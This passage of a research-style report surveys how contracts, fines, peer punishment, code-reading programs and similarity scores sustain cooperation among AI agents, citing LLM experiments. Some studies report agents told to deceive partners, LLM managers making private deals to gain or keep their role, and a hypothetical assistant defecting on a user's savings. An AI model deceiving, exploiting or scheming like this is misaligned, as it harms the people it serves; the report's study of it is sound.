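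On half of the boards, the red player could finish alone and the blue player couldn't. Tile contracts raised Blue's average score on these boards by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. Red loses 5 points for each chip it gives up, so if Blue needed one chip, a points contract that gave Red 6 to 20 points would have left Red better off for helping. But both players beat what they could have earned alone on only 10% of these boards with points contracts, 6% with tile contracts, and none with promises alone. The contracts therefore raised the players' combined score but usually gave Red no reason to sign.

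When models did bargain over points, the results were often lopsided. On the unequal boards, 39% of points contracts gave points to only one player. Red, which always opened the negotiation, secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. That share is much smaller than theory predicts for an agent that can make a final offer. On the unequal boards, GPT-4.1 playing Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

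In all these games, a model played with a copy of itself, so CT-Bench doesn't show how a contract would protect one company's agent from another's. All the models except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type. Contracts also did well when Tewolde and colleagues compared them with other mechanisms, although those games were much simpler.

### Fines

The marketplace could also fine any agent that does hasty work, whether or not A and B agree to it. With a fine of F points, A gets 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and 3 − F for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 − F for defecting. Cooperation is dominant when F is above 1, the same threshold as for the contract. Unlike with the contract, the agents can't remain in mutual defection by refusing to sign.

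A fine doesn't go to the victim, so an agent that cooperates with a defector still ends with 0. This matters most when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly judge 10% of careful work to be hasty, a fine of 1.5 points makes every careful agent lose an average of 0.15 points per swap. Under a contract, two careful agents would pay each other equally often and lose nothing on average. But a contract, unlike a fine, gives B a motive to claim that A's careful work was hasty, because B would receive the payment.

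A fine deters bad behavior only if agents believe the marketplace will collect it. Investigating a complaint costs money, so after a bad delivery the marketplace may prefer to skip the investigation and keep the offender as a paying customer. A published rule that software applies automatically makes the threat more believable. Fines can also break up cooperation, as when competition authorities fine cartels.

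The size of the fine also depends on the marketplace's goal. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) model an institution that spends θ points on each defector to lower the defector's payoff by âθ, where â measures how effective the spending is. Each punishment reduces the total payoff by (1 + â)θ, the institution's spending plus the defector's loss. They find that the cheapest incentive that achieves a target level of cooperation can differ from the one that gives the population the highest total payoff. In the running example, a fine above 1 costs nothing once all agents cooperate in response, but real populations include agents that keep defecting, and each fine they receive lowers the total.

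### When the agents have to punish each other

If no marketplace will collect a fine, the agents could punish defectors themselves, for example with the complaint that takes half a point from the complainant and 2 points from the target. After a final swap, this threat is not credible, because the victim gains nothing by complaining.

The threat to complain can become credible if another swap may follow. Suppose both agents expect a complaint after any lone defection, and stop cooperating for good if the victim doesn't file one. The victim loses 0.5 points by complaining. If it doesn't complain, it loses 1 point in every later swap, for an expected total of δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the continuation probability. It will therefore complain if δ is at least 1/3. A defector then gains 1 point but loses 2, so it is better off cooperating. The threshold is lower than the 1/2 needed for grim trigger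 because the prospect of future cooperation only has to outweigh the 0.5-point loss from complaining, rather than the 1-point gain from defecting.

In larger groups, each agent would rather let someone else complain. This is the same second-order free-riding that stern judging is meant to deter. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, show the problem in a formula. In a population where a share y always defect, a punisher earns

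Π(punisher) = Π(cooperator) − εy,

where Π is the average payoff, ε is the cost of punishing one defector, and the cooperator never punishes anyone. A punisher is always worse off than a plain cooperator as long as any defectors remain.

With the running example's payoffs and the complaint above, the average defector earns 1 − 2z more points than the average plain cooperator, where z is the share of agents that complain. Once more than half of the agents complain, defectors earn less than plain cooperators. But plain cooperators get the same protection as complainers without giving up points to complain, so they gradually replace them. If the complainers' share falls below half while some defectors are left, defectors again earn more than plain cooperators, and cooperation breaks down.

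An outside institution can support cooperation by paying the agents who enforce it. In a model by Nguyen and colleagues, paying agents who punish or reward others increased both cooperation and total payoffs, while paying agents who only cooperate had little effect. When the institution punished agents instead, only fining defectors worked consistently. Peer punishment increased cooperation the most, but peer rewards raised total payoffs more, because punishment directly lowers the payoffs of both agents involved.

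### People punish, but do language models?

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested peer punishment with people in experiments published in 2000 and 2002. In the later study, participants played a public goods game in groups that changed every round, so nobody who paid to punish a free-rider could benefit from that person's improved behaviour. Many still paid to punish, which a purely self-interested agent would not do, and contributions rose.

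The small language models in Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did not respond in this way. Teo had groups of four copies of a model play ten rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. Each token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In one condition, players could then spend a token to take 3 away from another player. Teo gives people's final-round contributions as 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it, based on Fehr and Gächter and on later work by Herrmann and colleagues. The table shows the results for six Qwen 2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

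| Model size | Final round without punishment | Final round with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 |

Punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size. One possible reason is that three of the models tended to punish the players who contributed most. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. The models didn't seem to be taking revenge, since being punished in one round had almost no relation to whom they punished in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference.

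These results come from a single-author working draft on one older family of models. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have tried to punish more than the data show. Still, the results suggest that a platform can't assume agents with the power to punish will use it the way people do.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose a group and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The researchers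 compared the models with people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
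| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The five reasoning models (the bottom rows) each contributed less than any of the four non-reasoning models. o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. One explanation it gave was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so o1-mini would maximise its payoff by contributing nothing.

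However, the other models' high contributions are weak evidence that sanctions sustain cooperation. GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions almost every time but practically never punished anyone, so fear of punishment can hardly explain its behaviour. The models also chose their own groups, and those inclined to contribute may have preferred the group with sanctions. Joining that group didn't ensure high contributions either, since o3-mini at medium effort always chose it but contributed only about half of its tokens.

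Punishment can leave agents with less than they would have earned without any cooperation. If everyone contributes nothing and nobody spends tokens on sanctions, each agent ends a round with 40 tokens, and every token contributed adds 0.6 to the average. At high effort, o3-mini's contributions should have brought it about 47.5 tokens per round, but it earned only 37. GPT-4o Mini contributed more than GPT-4o and earned almost 7 tokens less. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for most of these losses. The figures for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview come from single runs.

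### Putting one agent in charge of punishment

Second-order free-riding becomes less of a problem if one agent has the job of punishing. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in a five-player public goods game. A manager could see each player's contribution and, for each of its own tokens it spent, take three tokens from a player or give a player three. Because the rewards add tokens to the game, this arrangement is more generous than what Tewolde and colleagues call a cooperation mechanism.

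Without a manager or messages, Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of decisions and Qwen Plus in none. With a manager, Grok always contributed and Qwen did so in 56% to 76% of decisions. But the groups with managers could also send messages, and with messages alone, Grok contributed in 95% of decisions and Qwen in 62%.

Comparing groups that mix different models isolates the manager's effect better, because these groups could exchange messages with or without a manager. Removing the elected manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen and by only half a point in the mix without Qwen. A single Qwen agent among four copies of Claude cooperated well without a manager. In the mixed groups that also contained Grok, Qwen and Grok both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round.

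Paying the manager gives agents a reason to take the job, but also a reason to compete for it. When the manager received 5 extra tokens per round, all of the six models except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep the role. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen did. In groups made up of copies of one model, the first elected manager won all later elections.

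## Can agents cooperate because they can read, simulate or resemble one another?

Contracts and fines penalize hasty work after it is delivered. Because A and B are software, each may also be able to learn beforehand what the other will do by reading its code, running a copy of it, or knowing that they make decisions in similar ways. Any of these could link B's choice to A's within a single swap.

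The payoffs determine how closely the agents' choices must be linked. If A cooperates with probability q and B with probability p, A earns 1 + 2p − q on average. A therefore gains by cooperating if doing so makes B more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate.

### Programs that recognise a copy

Suppose the travel company and the law firm each submit a program to choose for them, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither owner can gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

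Two owners who submit this program get 2 points each. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A submitted program binds its owner, unlike a promise, and responds to what the partner submits, unlike an unconditional public commitment. This assumes that each program reads the code that will actually run, which a platform would have to verify.

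Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described such a program in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that CliqueBot defects even if the other program differs only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to find and check them in advance. Agents A and B would fail the comparison even if they ran on the same language model, because their owners gave them different instructions.

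### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that cooperate with any suitable partner, however that partner's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proof must follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can be used here because logicians can translate statements about what a program does into statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so an owner facing FairBot gets at most 2 points.

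When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they do when two players make circular commitments. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It holds that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

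1. If P is provable, then for each FairBot there is a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove steps 1 and 2, so they prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects only if its search fails. The proof depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate.

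FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 points when it could earn 3 by defecting. This resembles the second-order free-riding that weakens reputation systems. Among FairBots, unconditional cooperators earn as much as anyone, and if they become common, defectors can exploit them. PrudentBot, a second program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

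That second proof needs an extra axiom, which states that the original axioms don't contradict each other. FairBot defects on an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to establish that no such proof exists.

A real program can't search forever, but it can check every proof up to some length. Barasz and colleagues explain that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough, though they acknowledge that these programs are often very inefficient. Critch's paper develops a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. The approach suits short programs with clear rules much better than a language model with billions of weights.

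### Programs that run each other

Instead of looking for a proof, a program could run its partner's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running its partner's program. Otherwise, it runs that program and copies the action.

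If both owners submit this program, each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain lasts 1/ε runs on average. The last program to run cooperates, and each earlier one copies it, so both agents cooperate.

Now suppose A's owner submits a program that cooperates with probability q. B's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and A earns

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

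If ε is below 1/2, A's expected payoff rises with q, from 1 + 2ε when A always defects to a maximum of 2 points when A always cooperates. If ε is above 1/2, B's program copies A too rarely, so A does better by defecting.

A smaller ε makes defection less attractive but takes more computing. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers a defector's earnings from 1.2 points to 1.02 but lengthens the average chain from 10 runs to 100. Oesterheld's program loses a little to defectors, earning 1 − ε against a program that always defects, while FairBot earns 1. It also relies on the partner's program being unable to tell a simulation from the real swap. Otherwise, the partner would cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real swap.

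The two owners may also choose different designs, a case that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses. When FairBot meets Oesterheld's program, it cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program will certainly cooperate. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates without checking what FairBot does. So if it can be proved that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, then it will, and by Löb's theorem the two programs again cooperate.

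Programs that read each other's code can support much the same range of payoffs as repeated play, including very unequal ones. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium.

### Language models that write the programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. The researchers first took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public code library and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs with the strategies' names hidden, and for 84% with nearly every name in the code replaced by random characters. Written reasoning helped the weaker models a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%.

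A's task would be harder than this test. An unconditional cooperator and tit for tat both cooperate with a constant cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both. To choose its own action, A needs to know whether its opponent would retaliate.

Copies of Kimi K2, an open model, then wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two programs played a ten-round game and could read each other's code. Before the next stage, each model could study its partner's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told not to deceive or exploit their partner, and others were told to deceive where this helped.

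All three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type, and the other two exploited it only moderately. But this cooperation doesn't seem to depend much on reading code. The programs inspected their partner's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, relying on the history of play much as tit for tat does. Because both the rounds and the stages repeated, the experiment doesn't test whether reading code can sustain cooperation in a single swap.

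Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. The plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 point but takes 2 from the partner. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. That is generous, because each type competed only with the other two, and a program that none of the three wrote might do better.

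In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes an agent's code in response to the partner's current code, then revises it using the payoffs and any errors from test runs. This method solved several coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid. Agents have little reason to betray each other in coordination problems, so the results show that a model can fit its code to a partner's, but not that such code would keep two selfish agents cooperating.

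### Paying to simulate a partner

Often only one side can inspect the other, and doing so costs money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do and then choose the best reply.

In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 of savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a test environment first. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

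| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks away. With it, there is an equilibrium in which both sides gain. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect. In equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, so the expected loss that a simulation prevents equals the $7,000 it costs. Alice simulates five times out of six, so defecting brings Bobble $150,000 one time in six. That averages $25,000, the same as it would get by cooperating. Alice's expected gain is $16,250.

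Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble defect less often but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. At $1,000, she still simulates five times out of six, the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bobble defects only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, simulating can't make the deal worthwhile for her. At any price above zero, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks away without simulating.

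Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player being simulated. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulating player. It can harm both players when cooperation requires one of them to keep a secret. For example, player B might be willing to give player A limited access to a password-protected account, but not if A could learn the password by simulating B.

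Simulation of this kind doesn't help in the running example. A's best reply is to defect whatever it learns about B, so A has no reason to give up part of its payoff to simulate B, and B has no reason to cooperate. Oesterheld's program achieves cooperation there because its owner commits it to copying its partner, even when defecting would earn more. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such commitments by assuming that a player who has simulated its partner always chooses the best reply.

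### Agents that decide alike

Even if A and B can't read or run each other, they might know that they usually make the same decisions. This is plausible when many agents run on the same few models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that take this resemblance into account.

Suppose both agents follow strategy s, and A considers switching to s′. A assumes that B will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. The agents are in a *similarity equilibrium* if no switch looks profitable to either of them on this assumption:

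u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every alternative s′.

Here u is an agent's payoff, with its own strategy first and its partner's second. If b = 0, the partner never follows, and the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium. If b = 1, the partner always follows, and an agent compares only outcomes in which both do the same thing.

In the running example, suppose both agents cooperate. If A considers defecting, it expects B to follow with probability b. A would get 1 point if B follows and 3 if B doesn't, an average of b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b. When b is at least 1/2, this is no more than the 2 points A gets by cooperating. Now suppose both agents defect. If A considers cooperating, it would get 2 points if B follows and 0 otherwise, an average of 2b. This is more than the 1 point A gets by defecting when b is above 1/2. So when b is above 1/2, mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection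 isn't. Mixed strategies don't change this, since at these values of b A's expected payoff always grows with its own chance of cooperating.

The threshold is also 1/2 in the three-player Public Goods Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the highest price is the only equilibrium when b is above 2/3. For b between 0.4 and 0.5, the game has no similarity equilibrium, so the theory makes no prediction there.

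### Is resemblance a reason to cooperate?

The calculation treats A's choice as evidence about B's, and philosophers disagree about whether A should use such evidence. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that would give it reason to expect the best outcome. If A cooperates, it should expect a similar partner to cooperate too. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its action causes. A's choice doesn't affect B's, and defecting earns 1 more point whatever B does, so A should defect even against an exact copy.

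Barasz and colleagues trace the case for cooperation to Anatol Rapoport's work in the 1960s. Howard explained the argument by comparing two rational players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". But the players could also both conclude that they should defect. Two identical agents that follow causal decision theory both defect, and each can predict this perfectly.

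The argument for cooperation is stronger for software than for people because two agents may use the same module to decide, which makes it less clear that one can treat the other's choice as fixed while making its own. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave, without trying to settle the dispute. They accept that a causal reasoner won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however similar its partner is.

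Reading code avoids the dispute, because the program an owner submits affects what the other program does. A causal reasoner therefore has a reason to submit FairBot when its partner does. A 2023 model by Oesterheld and colleagues also avoids the dispute. Its agents submit policies that respond to a measure of how different the two policies are, so an agent that changes its policy also changes the measure and may change its partner's action.

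How often two agents have agreed in the past can mislead even an evidential reasoner. Suppose A and B each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same choice in 82% of cases, but A's choice is no evidence about B's, so the correct value of b is 0. If a platform reported 82% similarity, A would see a number well above the threshold even though it had no good reason to cooperate.

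### How nine language models used a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models the running example, told them to maximise their own points, and added that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and asked each model ten times at each value. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

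Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose largely at random throughout, cooperating only slightly more as the score rose.

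The models' written reasoning reflects the philosophical dispute. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection was dominant and that a partner who reasoned the same way would also defect. Claude sometimes made this argument too, even at 100%. At 80%, it sometimes calculated instead that cooperating would earn 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. Those figures assume that a partner who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one, which would raise the threshold for cooperating from 50% to 75%. The models mostly reasoned about their own payoffs and rarely about the total for both players, so those that cooperated seem to have treated cooperation as the selfish choice.

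Kundu and colleagues' theory predicted some changes in behaviour well. When they increased the benefit of cooperation to the partner, the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, depending on the version. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched more sharply from defection to cooperation.

Other changes affected cooperation even though they should not have. When the researchers gave the score as a difference instead of a similarity (10% different rather than 90% similar), Claude defected at every score, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. In the Public Goods Game, where the threshold is still 1/2, only Gemini cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated at all.

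### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score should matter only if it measures something relevant to the decision. Kundu and colleagues tested this with five of the models by telling them where the score came from. Seven of the ten sources were existing tests of things like moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge. The eighth compared how the two agents respond to similarity scores. The last two compared coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent.

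The source of the similarity score made little difference, although the prompt told the models to think hard about its importance. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher scores even when the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored those random scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated in the earlier experiment when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. For these models, a mention of similarity can prompt cooperation even when it gives them no evidence about the partner.

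The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. In one version, a formula compared the two models' answers, usually by counting how often they matched. In the others, each model rated how similar its partner was to itself after seeing the partner's answers, explanations, or both. The table shows the average payoff when the models played the running example, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2.

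| Test behind the score | Formula | Rated from answers and explanations | Rated from answers only | Rated from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

In the expert knowledge test, cooperation depended heavily on whether a formula or the models themselves scored their similarity. The models often gave different answers, so the formula produced low scores and they almost always defected. When the models judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as much more alike and cooperated more often. Explanations seem to contribute to the higher ratings, since ratings based on answers alone were consistently lower.

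Kundu and colleagues compared these payoffs with earlier results for repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. When the models rated each other, similarity scores ranked from tied for first with contracts to fourth, depending on the test and on what the models saw. Scores from the formula ranked second when based on the personality or moral tests, but the expert knowledge score barely raised payoffs above those from mutual defection. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments used different models.

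The averages also don't show which models bear the losses. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the five models, and on three of the tests even the formula gave it similarity scores of at least 62% with the others. A model that cooperates because of such a score gets 0 points against GPT-5.4 mini, which defects and gets 3. FairBot wouldn't make this mistake, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner will too. A score based on how each model responds to similarity scores might reveal the difference, but the real scores didn't include that measure.

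## Which mechanism works best when the same models play the same games?

Most experiments so far tested one mechanism at a time, each with its own models, payoffs and prompts, so they can't show whether a contract works better than a reputation record. Tewolde and colleagues gave the same six language models the same games and changed only the mechanism. As far as they know, this was the first such comparison. On average, contracts worked best, followed by mediation, repetition and reputation. But the order changed from game to game, and it may partly reflect how the researchers built each mechanism.

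### One theorem for four mechanisms

Theory alone gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the running example, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that adding any of the four mechanisms creates a subgame perfect equilibrium with the preferred outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this result requires a high enough continuation probability. Reputation also requires a record that covers an agent's past partners, their past partners, and so on.

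The proofs all follow the pattern of grim trigger. Players play a as long as everyone has done so, and switch to s* once anyone deviates. The threat deters because everyone prefers a to s*. It is credible because s* is an equilibrium, so no player gains by abandoning the punishment alone. With repetition, the punishment comes in later rounds. With reputation, players punish agents who have bad reputations, as under the standing rule. Mediation and contracts don't need a later round, because players who fail to agree on a plan play s* in the current game.

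For mediation and contracts, the proof also covers how the players choose a plan. Each player proposes the same plan, votes only for that plan, and refuses to accept any other. No player gains by departing from this strategy, but it assumes they all have the same plan in mind. If A and B followed it with two different plans, one would reject whichever plan won, and both would defect.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, and several better outcomes may also be equilibria. In the Traveler's Dilemma, both sellers prefer matching prices of 3, 4 or 5 to matching prices of 2, so the theorem supports all three equally. The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions, because its models saw only the last three rounds. With such short records, Tewolde and colleagues prove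 only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, whose threats need not be credible.

### How the comparison worked

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the four dilemmas from the start of this report and a version of the Stag Hunt. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself. In the Public Goods Game, they played in every possible group of three. The researchers ran each combination three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Under the reputation mechanism, agents changed partners at random after every round.

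The prompts left the games unnamed, labelled the actions with codes such as A0 and A1, and told each model to maximise its total points. Each model gave a percentage for every action, and software then drew an action at random with those probabilities. This let the models randomise, which language models do badly when they have to pick an action themselves.

The repeated games used δ = 0.8, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as comfortably enough, together with a three-round memory, to sustain cooperation. The margin depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 point and loses an expected 1.95 over three rounds of punishment. In the Trust Game, an owner who keeps the proceeds gains 10 points and then loses 6 in each punished round, for an expected loss of 11.7 over three rounds. If punishment lasts only that long, the owner has a slight incentive to share.

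The researchers ran 15 rounds and gave each one 0.8 times the weight of the round before it. The weights match the odds that each round would have been played if the game had ended at random, with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The first round therefore makes up about a fifth of the score and the first three about half, so models that start by defecting lower their group's score considerably, even if they cooperate later.

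Tewolde and colleagues tested two versions of reputation. The *basic record* showed a partner's own recent games. The *detailed record* also showed the games of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn.

For mediation and contracts, the models designed the terms themselves. Each player proposed a mediator or a contract, and then all players voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A mediator's plan listed one action for each possible number of players who delegated to it. A contract set the number of points a player would receive from the others or give to them for each action, and it took effect only if everyone signed. If such a contract rewards careful work with 5 points, two careful agents give each other 5 points, so neither gains any from the contract.

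### What a score means

The games have different payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues put them on a common scale:

score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an average of 1.77 points becomes (1.77 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.77. In the Trust Game, 9.31 points becomes (9.31 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.89. A single model can score below 0 if others exploit it, or above 1 if it takes more than its share.

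In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, the score averaged over all players is the share of cooperative choices, because each cooperative choice raises the total payoff by the same amount. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the average score measures how high the lower of the two sellers' prices was, because their average payoff always equals that price.

The Trust Game's score is less informative. The two players together earn 20 points if the investor adds money and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the owner does. The average score therefore measures only how often investors added money, not whether owners shared the proceeds.

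### The overall ranking and the order within each game

Without a mechanism, the models almost always defected, and the average score was 0.072. With contracts, it rose to 0.801. I calculated the table's scores for each game from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. The last column, for the Stag Hunt, shows points instead because their average doesn't include that game. Its best outcome gives each hunter 5 points.

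| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods Game | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average of the four | Stag Hunt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 4.79 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | 4.96 |
| Reputation, detailed record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | 4.89 |
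| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 4.33 |

Contracts outscore mediation almost entirely because of the Public Goods Game. Without that game, contracts would average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. When a mediator contributes only if all three players delegate, a single refusal prevents it from contributing. If each player delegated 78% of the time, independently of the others, all three would delegate in only 47% of games, which matches mediation's score.

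The top three mechanisms score almost equally in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition scored 0.77 in the main experiment. But when Tewolde and colleagues tried four other combinations of memory length and continuation probability, it scored between 0.84 and 0.86 each time, about the same as contracts.

Repetition did best in the Trust Game. Investors added money in 89% of rounds under repetition (counting early rounds more heavily), compared with 81% under mediation and 78% under contracts. Most owners probably shared, since an investor that saw the owner keep everything had good reason to stop investing.

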